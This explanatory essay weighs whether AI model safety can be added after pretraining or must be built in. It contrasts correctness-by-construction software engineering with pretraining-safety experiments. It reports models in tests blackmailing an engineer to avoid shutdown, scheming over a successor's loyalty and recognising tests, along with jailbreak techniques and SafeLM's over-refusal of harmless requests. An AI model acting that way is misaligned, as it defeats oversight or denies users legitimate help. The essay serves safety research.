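# Can safety be added to a pretrained AI model, or must it be built in from the start?

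## What it means to build safety in and to add it later

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. It is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of general text, and then train it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Safety here concerns both misuse, such as a person using a model to plan a cyberattack, and misalignment, in which the model itself acts against what its developers intended.

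Because most safety training comes late, researchers disagree about how much to rely on it. Some think safety has to shape a model from the start, as many software engineers believe it must for critical programs. Others think later training, or checks around the finished model, can be enough.

### How developers make a language model

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. A program splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts each token from those before it. Where a prediction is off, the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It has also learned from whatever the text contained,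 including chemistry and science fiction about rebellious machines.

Few developers publish how much of this work each stage takes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two much shorter stages followed, one using 100 billion tokens of selected text and one using up to 100 billion tokens to teach the models to handle long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised processors. Turning the base model into an assistant took about nine more days, including repeated runs with different settings.

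Midtraining usually means a shorter stage after the bulk of pretraining, in which the model still trains on documents, but better or more specialised ones. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that has less data than the first and more than the second. Developers often make technical changes at this stage too. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists better data, a new schedule for the size of the weight adjustments, and longer inputs. The loose definition matters for the safety debate because people who recommend "pretraining" for safety sometimes include midtraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) does so explicitly, and in its experiments midtraining made up the last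 10% of base-model training.

Post-training covers everything that turns the base model into a usable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and makes the model more likely to give the better kind. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a scoring program or a second model trained on human ratings rewards the good ones. Safety examples are mixed with much other material. Tice and colleagues, for example, post-trained their models on 2.15 million conversations, including about 150,000 on safety, and then on 270,000 pairs of answers, including 26,000 on safety.

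At deployment, the developer surrounds the model with checks that are not part of the network. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some risky topics to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The same network can therefore be released as quite different products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that those two November releases are one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

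### Where safety work happens today

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that most production systems still rely on safety training done after pretraining. Research has also concentrated on this later training. Tice and colleagues attribute that focus to an assumption that pretraining produces "a relatively neutral substrate", a capable model without much character, and that the later stages form its values.

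Developers also filter the pretraining text, though. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Model Card* lists safety filtering as a step in preparing the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions cleaning and filtering the data, followed by post-training towards the values in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the training summary for version 5.2 is not meaningfully different.

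Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort safety measures by whether they act on the training data, the weights, or the deployed system. Large developers combine several of these kinds of measures. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate headings for model training, safeguards while the model is running, monitoring of accounts after launch, control of the model's own actions, and restricted access for trusted users.

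### Three meanings of "built in"

People who say that safety must be built in do not all mean the same thing, and some of the disagreement comes from this.

To build safety into a program's design, software engineers first write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. They then develop the program in steps and check each step against the specification, an approach called correctness by construction. By the time they finish the program, they also have the evidence that it meets the specification. Nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand, so it is an open question what the equivalent would be for a language model.

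When machine-learning researchers talk about building safety in, they usually mean changing the pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful passages to explain the harm. For example, a bare web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and derived moral lessons from those dialogues. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also changes ordinary text, inserting short safety reflections between its sentences, on the ground that a model may pick up unsafe behaviour even from text that looks harmless. Building safety in "from the start" is a matter of degree. Sam and colleagues compared models that first received safety material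 at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%.

Safety can also be part of the architecture, the way the network is divided up and connected. A 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a study of a method that confines dual-use knowledge, which has both good and dangerous applications, to particular modules of a language model. The operator can switch those modules on or off to control what the model knows for a given user.

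SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues trained, has built-in safety by one of these meanings and retrofitted safety by another. Its text included safety material from the start of pretraining, so its safety is built in as far as data goes. Its architecture is ordinary, with no part set aside for safety. Maini and colleagues published report cards on the harmful content of the text, but their evidence about the model's behaviour comes from tests on networks that had already been trained, so a software engineer would say that they retrofitted the assurance.

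The kind of training text also doesn't determine whether safety was built in or added later. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a finished base model on machine-written stories and essays that look like pretraining documents. This is a retrofit because the model already existed, even though the technique comes from pretraining. Checks around a model are harder to classify because they don't change the network, but an engineer may have planned them from the start as part of the system.

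### Safe behaviour and assurance

The most common measure of safe behaviour is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. A lower rate indicates safer behaviour. If a model complies with 24 of 200 such requests, its rate is 12%. If it complies with only 6 after safety training, the rate falls to 3%.

Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the model was tested. A base model does not respond to requests the way an assistant does, so Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as the openings of texts and counted how often the model continued them. Sam and colleagues used plain requests and also a harder test, in which a program searches for a string of characters that makes a particular model more likely to comply when added to a request. A rate of 3% under that attack would be a much stronger result than 3% on the plain requests.

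Some tests measure a model's propensity, or what it tends to do, rather than its knowledge, which is what it has learned and could in principle use. Tice and colleagues measured propensity with 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one acceptable and one misaligned action, and scored models by how often they chose the misaligned one. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the designing AI's own values. A model can do well on such a test and still know exactly how to carry out the harmful action.

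Assurance is justified confidence that a system has some stated property, together with the evidence for it. A good test result is part of that evidence, but often a small part. Even if the model in the example had complied with none of the 200 requests, it might still not be safe. A model that complies 1.5% of the time would get that result about once in twenty attempts, and over a million similar requests it would give harmful help about 15,000 times. This estimate assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but attackers look for requests that do not.

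Training can also improve a test score without improving the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Kutasov and colleagues tested models on fictional dilemmas in which some had, for example, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar dilemmas lowered the rate of such behaviour in the test, but it did not lower misalignment on separate audits that the training had not covered. They call this kind of fix risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving most of it in place. Maini and colleagues similarly call near-zero attack success rates straight after safety training misleading, because shallow safety training can fail when someone trains the model further on harmless data.

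Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of written assurance. The company argues from numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour during testing weaker evidence of safety. Readers who doubt the conclusion can look for the weakest claim.

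Whether safety can be added later is a question about both behaviour and assurance, meaning how a model acts and whether anyone has good grounds to trust it. A model made safe after pretraining might behave well without anyone being able to know it, and a model trained on safety data from the start might be no easier to vouch for. Arguments from software engineering are mostly about assurance, while pretraining experiments mostly report behaviour, so a result about one does not necessarily settle a claim about the other.

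### Four views and where they part

Software engineers in the correctness-by-construction tradition, which goes back to computer scientists such as Edsger Dijkstra, hold that assurance must be built in while a system is being made. Maini and colleagues hold that safety should enter during pretraining, and Tice and colleagues also recommend this, as a complement to post-training. Kutasov and colleagues, who work on Anthropic's models, come closest to the view that later training is enough. They attribute the failures they studied largely to gaps in the safety training, and they repaired much of the damage without repeating pretraining. Siddiqui and colleagues partly support the view that guarantees must come from outside the network. They want hard limits on what a system may do, enforced in part by guardrails around the model, but they think no single layer is sufficient.

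Some of the disagreement is about facts. People dispute whether the software industry's figures on defects and costs show that building quality in works better, or only that careful teams do good work. They also dispute whether safety added after pretraining survives further training, and whether developers can remove dangerous knowledge once a network has learned it. Other disagreements are about standards, both what evidence would entitle a developer to rely on a model and which lessons from conventional software apply to a system that learns from data. The debate also involves the expense of retraining and the safety tax, which is the general ability a model loses, or the extra cost it incurs, for the sake of safety.

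## The case from software engineering for building assurance in

The oldest of the four views comes from engineers who write software for aircraft, warships and smart-card systems. Its best-documented advocates are Anthony Hall, Rod Chapman, Peter Amey and their colleagues at Praxis, a company in Bath, England, that used a method called correctness by construction on commercial and government projects from the early 1990s. They hold that it costs less to develop a program together with the grounds for trusting it than to write the program first and look for those grounds afterwards.

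### Why testing is not enough

A program can take an enormous number of paths, depending on its inputs, and tests exercise only a few of them. Chapman (2005), in *Correctness by Construction*, gives the target for commercial aircraft as no more than one failure in a billion flying hours. That is more than 114,000 years, as Amey (2002) notes in *Correctness By Construction*. Even a thousand copies of the software running continuously would need over a century to log that many hours. Testing can show that a program is fairly reliable, but not that it meets this target.

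The other objection is cost. According to Amey, projects of this kind typically spend more than half their time, and sometimes up to 80%, on integration and validation, when errors are most expensive to repair. If a fault found then comes from a misunderstanding in the first month, the team has to correct the documents, change the code and repeat tests the program had already passed.

Chapman sums up the alternative in three principles: prevent defects at every stage, remove any remaining defects as soon as possible, and say things only once. The reason for the third is that two descriptions of the same thing can become inconsistent.

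### From requirements to code

The project with the fullest public account is Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room. The door opens if a visitor's smart card and fingerprint are both in order. The US National Security Agency (NSA) hired Praxis to redevelop one part of the system, partly to measure the method's costs and defects under controlled conditions. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) describes the steps.

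On the first day, the team defined the boundary of the system, separating the security-critical core from the supporting software and from things outside the project's control, such as the door latch. They then listed the few properties that had to hold for the system to be secure, leaving out those that only made it useful or pleasant to use.

The developers then wrote the formal specification, about 100 pages in Z, a notation based on logic and set theory, with an explanation in English. Z describes each operation by relating the system's state before it to the state after, without specifying the steps between them. The developers can therefore decide what the system should do before anyone decides how it will do it. Because the description is mathematical, they can also prove things about it, including that any system meeting the specification has the required security properties.

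Such proofs found many faults in SHOLIS, an earlier Praxis system that advises crews on whether a helicopter can safely take off from or land on a naval ship. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports that the engineers carried out about 150 proofs on SHOLIS's Z documents. Many were meant to establish exactly when an operation was possible. Some operations broke a rule that the specification required to hold at all times. Others had missing cases, such as what should happen when a user tries to increase a value that is already at its limit. Two teams had already formally reviewed the specification, yet the proofs exposed 50 faults in it. Over the same period, and with similar effort, a separate team wrote test cases from the same specification and found four faults.

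After the specification, the Tokeneer team wrote a more detailed design, again in Z. It settled questions that the specification had left open, such as which of two possible actions takes priority and how the system stores its audit log. Under the team's principle of "Step, don't leap", each document differs only a little from the one before, so a reviewer can check it against that one. By the time the programmers started coding, the team had already made most of the hard decisions. The programmers wrote 203 lines a day while coding, but the average over the whole project was only 38.

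### SPARK and what its tools can prove

The code itself was in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada with extra annotations. Chapman is one of its designers.

SPARK exists because most programming languages are ambiguous. Many, for example, do not fix the order in which a computer evaluates the parts of an expression. If one part changes a value that another part uses, two compilers can turn the same source code into programs that behave differently. A tool that reads only the source code then cannot determine what the program does. SPARK's designers removed the features that cause such problems. In the version that Praxis used, a function could return a result but could not change anything else. That version also left out pointers, because they let a program reach the same memory under several names.

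Every SPARK program is also a legal Ada program, so teams can use ordinary Ada compilers, textbooks and training. Amey considers this essential and gives Newspeak as a cautionary example. It was an elegant and exact language, but nobody could buy a compiler for it or hire staff who knew it.

A small example from Amey's article shows what the tools do. An aircraft has three levels of alert, and a bell should ring in the cockpit for a warning or a caution but not for an advisory. As a SPARK contract, that requirement takes one line:

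```ada
type Alert is (Warning, Caution, Advisory);

function RingBell (Event : Alert) return Boolean;
--# return Event = Warning or Event = Caution;
```

An Ada compiler ignores the last line as a comment. SPARK's analysis tool, the Examiner, reads it as a promise about the function's result.

Suppose the programmer sets the result to true for a warning and false for an advisory, but forgets the caution. For a caution, the function then returns whatever was in that piece of memory. Most random values count as true, which is the right answer here, so the function passes nearly every test and fails occasionally for no visible reason. Amey simplified this example from a real fault in a military aircraft's software, which a week of testing had failed to find. The engineers converted the module to SPARK and found the fault in 20 minutes. The Examiner had traced each path through the code and flagged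 one on which the result might be undefined. This check, called data-flow analysis, does not need the contract.

Checking the code against its contract catches a different mistake. If the programmer remembers the caution but sets its result to false, every path produces a definite value, so data-flow analysis finds no error. But for each path, the Examiner also generates a verification condition, a statement that must be true for the code to meet its contract. For the caution path, the condition is that "false" equals "the event is a warning or a caution". Since the event is a caution, the right-hand side is true, and the condition can't be proved. Once the programmer corrects the value, the tools can prove all the conditions, which shows that the function meets its contract for every possible input. A tester could check this function's three inputs by hand, but the method also works when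 there are far too many inputs to try.

Information-flow analysis shows which inputs can influence which outputs. The programmer declares the intended dependencies, and the Examiner compares them with the code. On SHOLIS, safety-critical and less critical functions ran on the same processor, and the team used this analysis to show that the less critical code could not wrongly interfere with critical data.

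The tools can also prove that a program has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list. For example, computing the average of two numbers as (A + B) / 2 can fail because the sum is too large for the computer to hold, even when the average is not. The Examiner generates a condition that the sum always fits, even if the programmer has written no contract. The SHOLIS team proved such conditions for the whole program, because a crash anywhere could have stopped the critical parts.

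Most of the proving is automatic. Of about 9,000 verification conditions on SHOLIS, software proved around three quarters unaided, and engineers dealt with nearly all the others using an interactive proof tool. The tools had improved a good deal by January 2005. Chapman (2005) reports in *Recent results with Correctness by Construction and SPARK* that they proved all but 515 of 18,655 conditions on a naval stores system.

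King and colleagues acknowledge that their tools could not reason precisely about rounding errors, so testing, rather than proof, found faults in two small but critical calculations. Proofs about the source code also provide little information about faults in the compiler or the hardware. King and colleagues expected testing to remain important for the foreseeable future, both for these problems and for matters such as timing.

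### Evidence as a by-product

Amey observes that showing that a system is correct is usually harder than making it correct, so he thinks a sensible process produces the evidence along the way. *Industrial case study* (Croxford, 2006) lists "Generate evidence as you go" as one of the method's principles.

The Tokeneer team proved that the specification had the security properties, and proved for a sample of cases that the design was faithful to the specification. They then proved some of the security properties again for the code, and derived the system tests from the design. An outsider can examine each piece of this evidence separately. NSA reviewers found that people could learn to read Z in a few days, although writing it well takes longer. SPARK proofs are even easier to check, because anyone with the tools can rerun them.

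A language model tested after training has no such chain behind it, because nobody began with an exact specification.

### Five projects

In a short summary, *Correctness by Construction*, Hall promises fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code, with productivity of up to around 30 lines per day. Chapman published the figures for five projects.

| Project | Year | Purpose | Lines of code | Lines per day | Defects per kloc |
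|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDIS | 1992 | Air traffic control in London | 197,000 | about 13 | 0.75 |
| SHOLIS | 1997 | Helicopter operations on ships | 27,000 | 7 | 0.22 |
| MULTOS CA | 1999 | Certification authority for smart cards | 100,000 | 28 | 0.04 |
| SAWCS | 2001 | Naval stores management | 39,000 | 11 | 0.05 |
| Tokeneer | 2003 | Biometric access control | 10,000 | 38 | 0 |

The MULTOS system has 100,000 lines of code and had 0.04 defects per thousand lines after delivery, or four defects in total. At CDIS's defect density, a program of the same size would have had 75.

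Praxis defined a defect broadly, as any error in a document, design, manual or piece of code once the item is under change control or with the client. The formal specification determines what counts as an error. The figures in the table are for defects after delivery. Praxis had a financial reason to care about these, because it repaired defects in CDIS, SHOLIS and MULTOS free of charge under warranty.

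The 27,000 lines counted for SHOLIS include only Ada declarations and statements. The files also contained 74,000 lines of SPARK annotations, so the project involved much more writing than the table suggests. If Praxis had counted the annotations as code, the defect density would have looked even lower.

All five projects followed correctness by construction, but CDIS was the only one without strong static verification, the kind of analysis that SPARK makes possible. It also had the highest defect density, more than three times that of SHOLIS. This is what one would expect if Chapman is right, but CDIS was also the earliest and largest of the five, and a table of a company's own projects cannot separate the effects of these differences.

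Tokeneer has the best independent check. A separate firm, SPRE, built an automated test environment that simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks. The tests found two failures within the scope of the project, both omissions from the user manual. SPRE concluded with 90% confidence that the core's reliability exceeded 0.9999 in the situations SPRE had defined. Barnes and colleagues add that nobody can be sure the core has no defects. The project took 260 person-days, and Croxford quotes the NSA's judgment that the method produces code "more quickly and reliably and at lower cost than traditional methods".

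But Tokeneer is a small system built by specialists. Barnes and colleagues ask whether the process would scale to very large systems and whether people outside Praxis could follow it. The next two cases bear on both questions.

### The Hercules transport aircraft

In the 1990s Lockheed rebuilt the C-130 Hercules, a military transport aircraft, as the C-130J. It depended on new software, with about 200,000 lines in the main computers and their backups. Lockheed already had its own constructive approach to specification and design. It added SPARK partway through the project, after the UK Ministry of Defence chose the aircraft and asked for extensive static analysis.

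Lockheed later reported that code quality was ten times better than the industry norm for Level A software, the class of aviation software whose failure would prevent safe flight or landing. It also reported that productivity was four times that of previous comparable programmes, and that formal testing for certification cost less than a fifth of the usual amount. Engineers often say that meeting the Level A standard makes software five times as expensive, but Lockheed put development at half the typical cost of code that is not safety-critical. Each of these figures has a different baseline, and no second team built the same software in the ordinary way for comparison.

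A closer comparison came from the UK, where the ministry had another company, Aerosystems International, analyse all the aircraft's software after certification. Various subcontractors had written the software in several languages. Praxis' brochure *SPARK* reports that the SPARK code had a tenth as many remaining errors as the ordinary Ada code, which had a tenth as many as the code in C, a widely used language with far fewer built-in checks.

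The same analysis found safety-critical errors in software already certified at Level A, and no statistically significant difference in errors between Level A code and code at the less demanding Level B. Amey takes this as a reason to question the extra testing that Level A requires. The lack of a difference may be the most useful result for his side of the argument, since it suggests that how programmers wrote the code mattered more than how thoroughly it was tested afterwards.

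### Android and Rust

The largest recent body of evidence comes from outside Praxis and concerns memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Attackers can often use one to take over a device. Programs in C and C++ are prone to these flaws. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them with rules about which part of a program may use a piece of data at a given time, and its compiler rejects code that breaks the rules. SPARK's developers adopted the same idea in 2019 when they added pointers to their language.

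Google began writing new parts of its Android operating system in Rust, while leaving much of the old code in place. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its historical data for C and C++. Google describes this as a more than thousandfold reduction, although people have had longer to find flaws in the older code.

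These densities are not comparable with those in the Praxis table, because Google counted a single class of security flaw while Praxis counted errors of every kind. The apparent closeness of a thousand per million lines, or one per kloc, to the 0.75 per kloc of CDIS is therefore misleading.

Vander Stoep's figures on development effort are relevant to the cost argument. For changes of similar size, Rust code needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ and spent about 25% less time in review. Google also had to withdraw accepted Rust changes less often, and for medium and large changes the rate was about a quarter of that for C++. The comparison covers only Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, so it is less likely that Rust just attracted better programmers. The figures also address part of the worry about scale, since they come from thousands of ordinary changes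 to one of the world's most widely used operating systems.

Rust gives Google a much weaker guarantee than SPARK gave Praxis. Rust's compiler rules out one family of errors but does not check a program against a specification. That protection also has gaps. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer must prevent some errors that the compiler would otherwise rule out. The one potential vulnerability arose in such code. Google fixed it before release, and a separate protection in Android's memory system would have made it impossible to exploit. More recently, *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) described how a Microsoft team used AI tools to find memory-safety bugs in Rust's own core libraries. Programs with no unsafe code of their own could trigger some of these bugs, because a language's guarantee depends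 on the code beneath it being correct.

### Why late analysis disappoints

Static analysis is powerful, but Chapman argues that its power late in development depends on how well the program was designed. "You can't polish dirt", as he puts it, so a developer can't rely on writing a program in the usual way and running the tools at the end.

Part of the reason is ambiguity. Suppose a tool analyzes an expression whose result depends on the order of evaluation, and the language doesn't specify that order. If the tool assumes left to right, its conclusions are wrong whenever the compiler works from right to left. If it checks every order, the number of possibilities can double with each further choice, and the analysis soon takes too long to be practical. The programmer could have avoided the problem by writing the expression differently, but the tool has to analyze the program as written.

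A finished program may also lack any exact statement of what it is for. Barnes and colleagues describe a reviewer who can see what the code does but doesn't know what it is supposed to do. Without the contract on the bell function, a tool could still detect that the result was undefined for a caution, but not that false was the wrong answer.

Even a correct finding may come too late to help much. If the analysis reveals a poor structure, the program needs a redesign, and by then the developer may lack the time or money for one. Smaller repairs are expensive too. Martin Croxford of Praxis and James Sutton of Lockheed, whose paper the Praxis brochure reprints, explain that regulators and sound practice can require a team to repeat its checks on all the software around a change, not just the changed lines.

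According to Chapman, the British military had been trying since about the mid-1980s to evaluate critical software by analysing it after it was built. He says most of these efforts were slow and expensive, with dubious results, and that the approach failed completely on the Chinook helicopter.

The C130J review supports Chapman's point, even though Aerosystems found serious errors in finished code. Proving properties of the SPARK code was cheaper than doing weaker forms of analysis on the rest, although Lockheed had not done those proofs during development. The analysts examined all of the code after it was finished, but they got further with the code that had been written for analysis. One drawback Chapman lists is that SPARK is unsuitable for retrospective use. A team with an ordinary Ada program has to rewrite the relevant parts first, as the C130J engineers did with the module that had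 taken them a week.

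## The case for starting safety in pretraining, and how early it must start

The C-130J engineers could rewrite a faulty module in SPARK before analysing it. Nobody can rewrite a trained network's weights that way, so machine-learning researchers who want to build safety in work on the training text instead. Maini and colleagues end their discussion much as a Praxis engineer might: "Safety cannot be bolted on; it must be built in." But their claim is about how a model behaves, not about assurance.

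### Why later training may not reach deep enough

Maini and colleagues think post-training changes a model's responses but doesn't remove what it learned from harmful text, or, as they put it, "alignment is not unlearning". They compare a model to an onion, in which later training can peel away risks near the surface but can't reach those the model absorbed early on.

Sam and colleagues cite research by Xiangyu Qi and others, who found that the effects of safety training are often limited to the first few tokens of a response. Such a model has learned to open with an apology, so an attacker who gets it past the opening may get a full answer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining was far more robust. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026)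 reaches the same conclusion from experiments by Maini's and Sam's teams. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also point out in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) that pretraining covers far more kinds of situation than post-training does, so a model has more chances to learn how a value applies.

The case for starting safety in pretraining combines the claim that harmful learning from pretraining is hard to remove with the claim that safe behaviour learned then would last just as well. The second claim needs its own experiments, and even the first has exceptions. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, expecting that the models might drift back towards what they had learned in pretraining. But the models made misaligned choices at roughly the same rate as they had after post-training.

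In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues made an early attempt to put safety into pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored the training text by how well it matched human preferences and trained the model on the text with a marker for the score, so that a user could later ask for the preferred kind of text. In models with about 100 million weights, this produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did, according to Sam and colleagues.

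### How Maini and colleagues made SafeLM

SafeLM has 1.7 billion weights, and its developers changed the training text in five steps.

To score web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, the team had a commercial OpenAI model rate a sample of pages, then used its ratings to train one lightweight classifier and choose another. Each page got the higher of the two classifiers' scores, because the team cared more about catching harmful text than about avoiding false alarms. Some candidate classifiers scored harmless pages far too high. One gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses because it counted sunlight as "potential radiation exposure".

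The rewriting covered passages scored 1 to 3 and used twelve formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures. Each sentence had to be safe even when read alone. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens.

The team turned passages that scored 4 or 5 into the refusal dialogues, in which the refusal comes with a reason and, where possible, an alternative. To vary the dialogues, they often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. They presented the moral lessons as educational web pages, so that the model would also be trained on the same principles outside conversations.

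In the last step, the team inserted a warning token at random in harmful passages, in about 5% of positions, and never in safe ones, so the model learned to predict it near harmful text. While the model is writing, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and calculates how likely the warning token is to come next in each. It then drops the half where the token is most likely and goes on with the most likely of the remaining continuations.

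Even the model pretrained on unmodified web text scored near zero immediately after safety training, so the team compared the models after benign fine-tuning, or further training on harmless data, in this case school mathematics problems.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unmodified text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
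| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral-education articles | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tokens, with SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues report that the refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral education lowered it by 5.1, yet they credit moral education with the largest gain. Each step builds on the one before, so the reductions might also have been different if the steps had come in another order.

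The final drop, from 20.0% to 8.4%, depends partly on SafeBeam. Anyone who downloads the weights can generate text without it, which removes that part of the protection. The changes to the text account for the fall from 38.8% to 20.0%, which is still a large effect given that the models had the same safety training afterwards.

The team's most direct evidence for starting early comes from the warning token. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time when the team had introduced the token only in fine-tuning, and about 8% of the time when they had used it throughout pretraining. But pretraining also gave the model far more tagged text, so the difference could be due to the earlier start, the larger amount of tagged text, or both.

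SafeLM's developers found almost no loss of general ability. Across nine standard benchmarks, the model trained on unmodified text averaged 42.8%, and the one trained on rewritten text, refusals and moral education averaged 42.9%. Their test of excessive refusal also looked fine, but Minder and colleagues have since found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice as many as their own models. *Beyond Safe Data* gives an example in which SafeLM declined to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style because the style was not "culturally appropriate".

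Much of this seems to come from SafeLM's post-training. When Minder and colleagues gave SafeLM's base model their own post-training instead, refusals of harmless requests fell to 17.3%, but the attack success rate rose. Some of SafeLM's apparent safety was therefore a general tendency to refuse that it learned in post-training.

### Why safe text is not enough

The oddest result in the table is that removing all the harmful text made the model easier to misuse (43.8%) than leaving everything in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Sam and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Maini's, saw a similar pattern in base models, where the one trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary text generation.

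Another reason, from *Beyond Safe Data*, is that a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. To test this, the researchers invented a small set of drugs and effects and trained models with 135 million weights on statements about them. Statements that went from drug to effect, such as that drug B leads to heart failure, counted as safe even when the effect was bad, because patients need to know about side effects. Statements that went from a bad effect to a drug counted as harmful, because they tell a reader how to injure someone.

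The researchers then removed every harmful statement from the training text. The models still learned to answer harmful questions, apparently by reversing facts from the safe examples. After safety training, they refused when asked directly. But if an attacker supplied the start of the answer, they named a correct drug 31% of the time, and after benign fine-tuning they did so 43% of the time. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings worked even worse, with rates of 43% and 62%. Removing every mention of a bad effect brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

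In the experiment, a harmful answer is a single fact read backwards, so it is unusually easy to recover. Instructions for a real weapon require many facts, so filtering out some of them may do more good than it did in the experiment. The result is more relevant to everyday subjects such as medicine, where the same fact can help one person and harm another.

The researchers' own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts a "safety reflection" into the training text after every segment of up to about 100 words. Each reflection is a small classifier's verdict, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm, and the token that ends a text comes after every unsafe verdict. Post-training uses the same format. The finished model therefore labels its own writing every few sentences and stops after an unsafe label. In one test, an attacker wrote the start of an answer about tax fraud. The model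 completed the sentence, labelled it as illegal and stopped.

In the invented world, this lowered the two attack success rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, while accuracy on legitimate questions was 75%. The idea is close to SafeLM's warning token, but it works with ordinary text generation. The protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model, because it largely fails if outsiders can fine-tune the weights freely.

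### What a model learns to expect of AI

SafeLM and Safety Reflection Pretraining are mainly about misuse. Tice and colleagues studied misalignment because they worried that a model may learn how an AI behaves from training text about AI. If most of that text describes machines that deceive people or seize power, a model acting as an AI assistant may behave the same way. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

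They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They trained one on unmodified text. For another, they removed about 9% of the text by filtering out documents that mentioned AI laboratories, fictional machines such as HAL 9000, or intelligent machines doing harm. For the other two, they kept the unmodified text and added synthetic documents, amounting to about 1% of the data, about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems chose a misaligned action in one model's synthetic documents and an aligned action in the other's.

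Language models wrote the synthetic documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film summaries. The researchers based them on 2,671 of their 4,174 test questions, with thousands of documents for each question. They left the other 1,503 without documents to check whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column covers the questions with matching documents, after all four models had received identical post-training and a prompt calling them helpful, honest and harmless.

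| Pretraining text | Base model, questions with matching documents | Base model, other questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and it worked nearly as well on questions with no corresponding documents. A 25-point gap between the first and last models remained after post-training.

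The model trained on text about misaligned AI was the worst of the four as a base model, yet after post-training it did better than the one trained on unmodified text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, which would fit Maini's result with safe-only text. But when Tice's team added misaligned examples only during midtraining, the rate after post-training was 42%, so exposure to bad examples is not a dependable safety measure.

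Training on the aligned examples lowered average scores on seven general-ability benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on when the examples were introduced. The model that saw them throughout training dropped from 85% to 74% on one set of basic science questions. Tice and colleagues consider the overall loss small, but note that they couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to see how much scores vary by chance.

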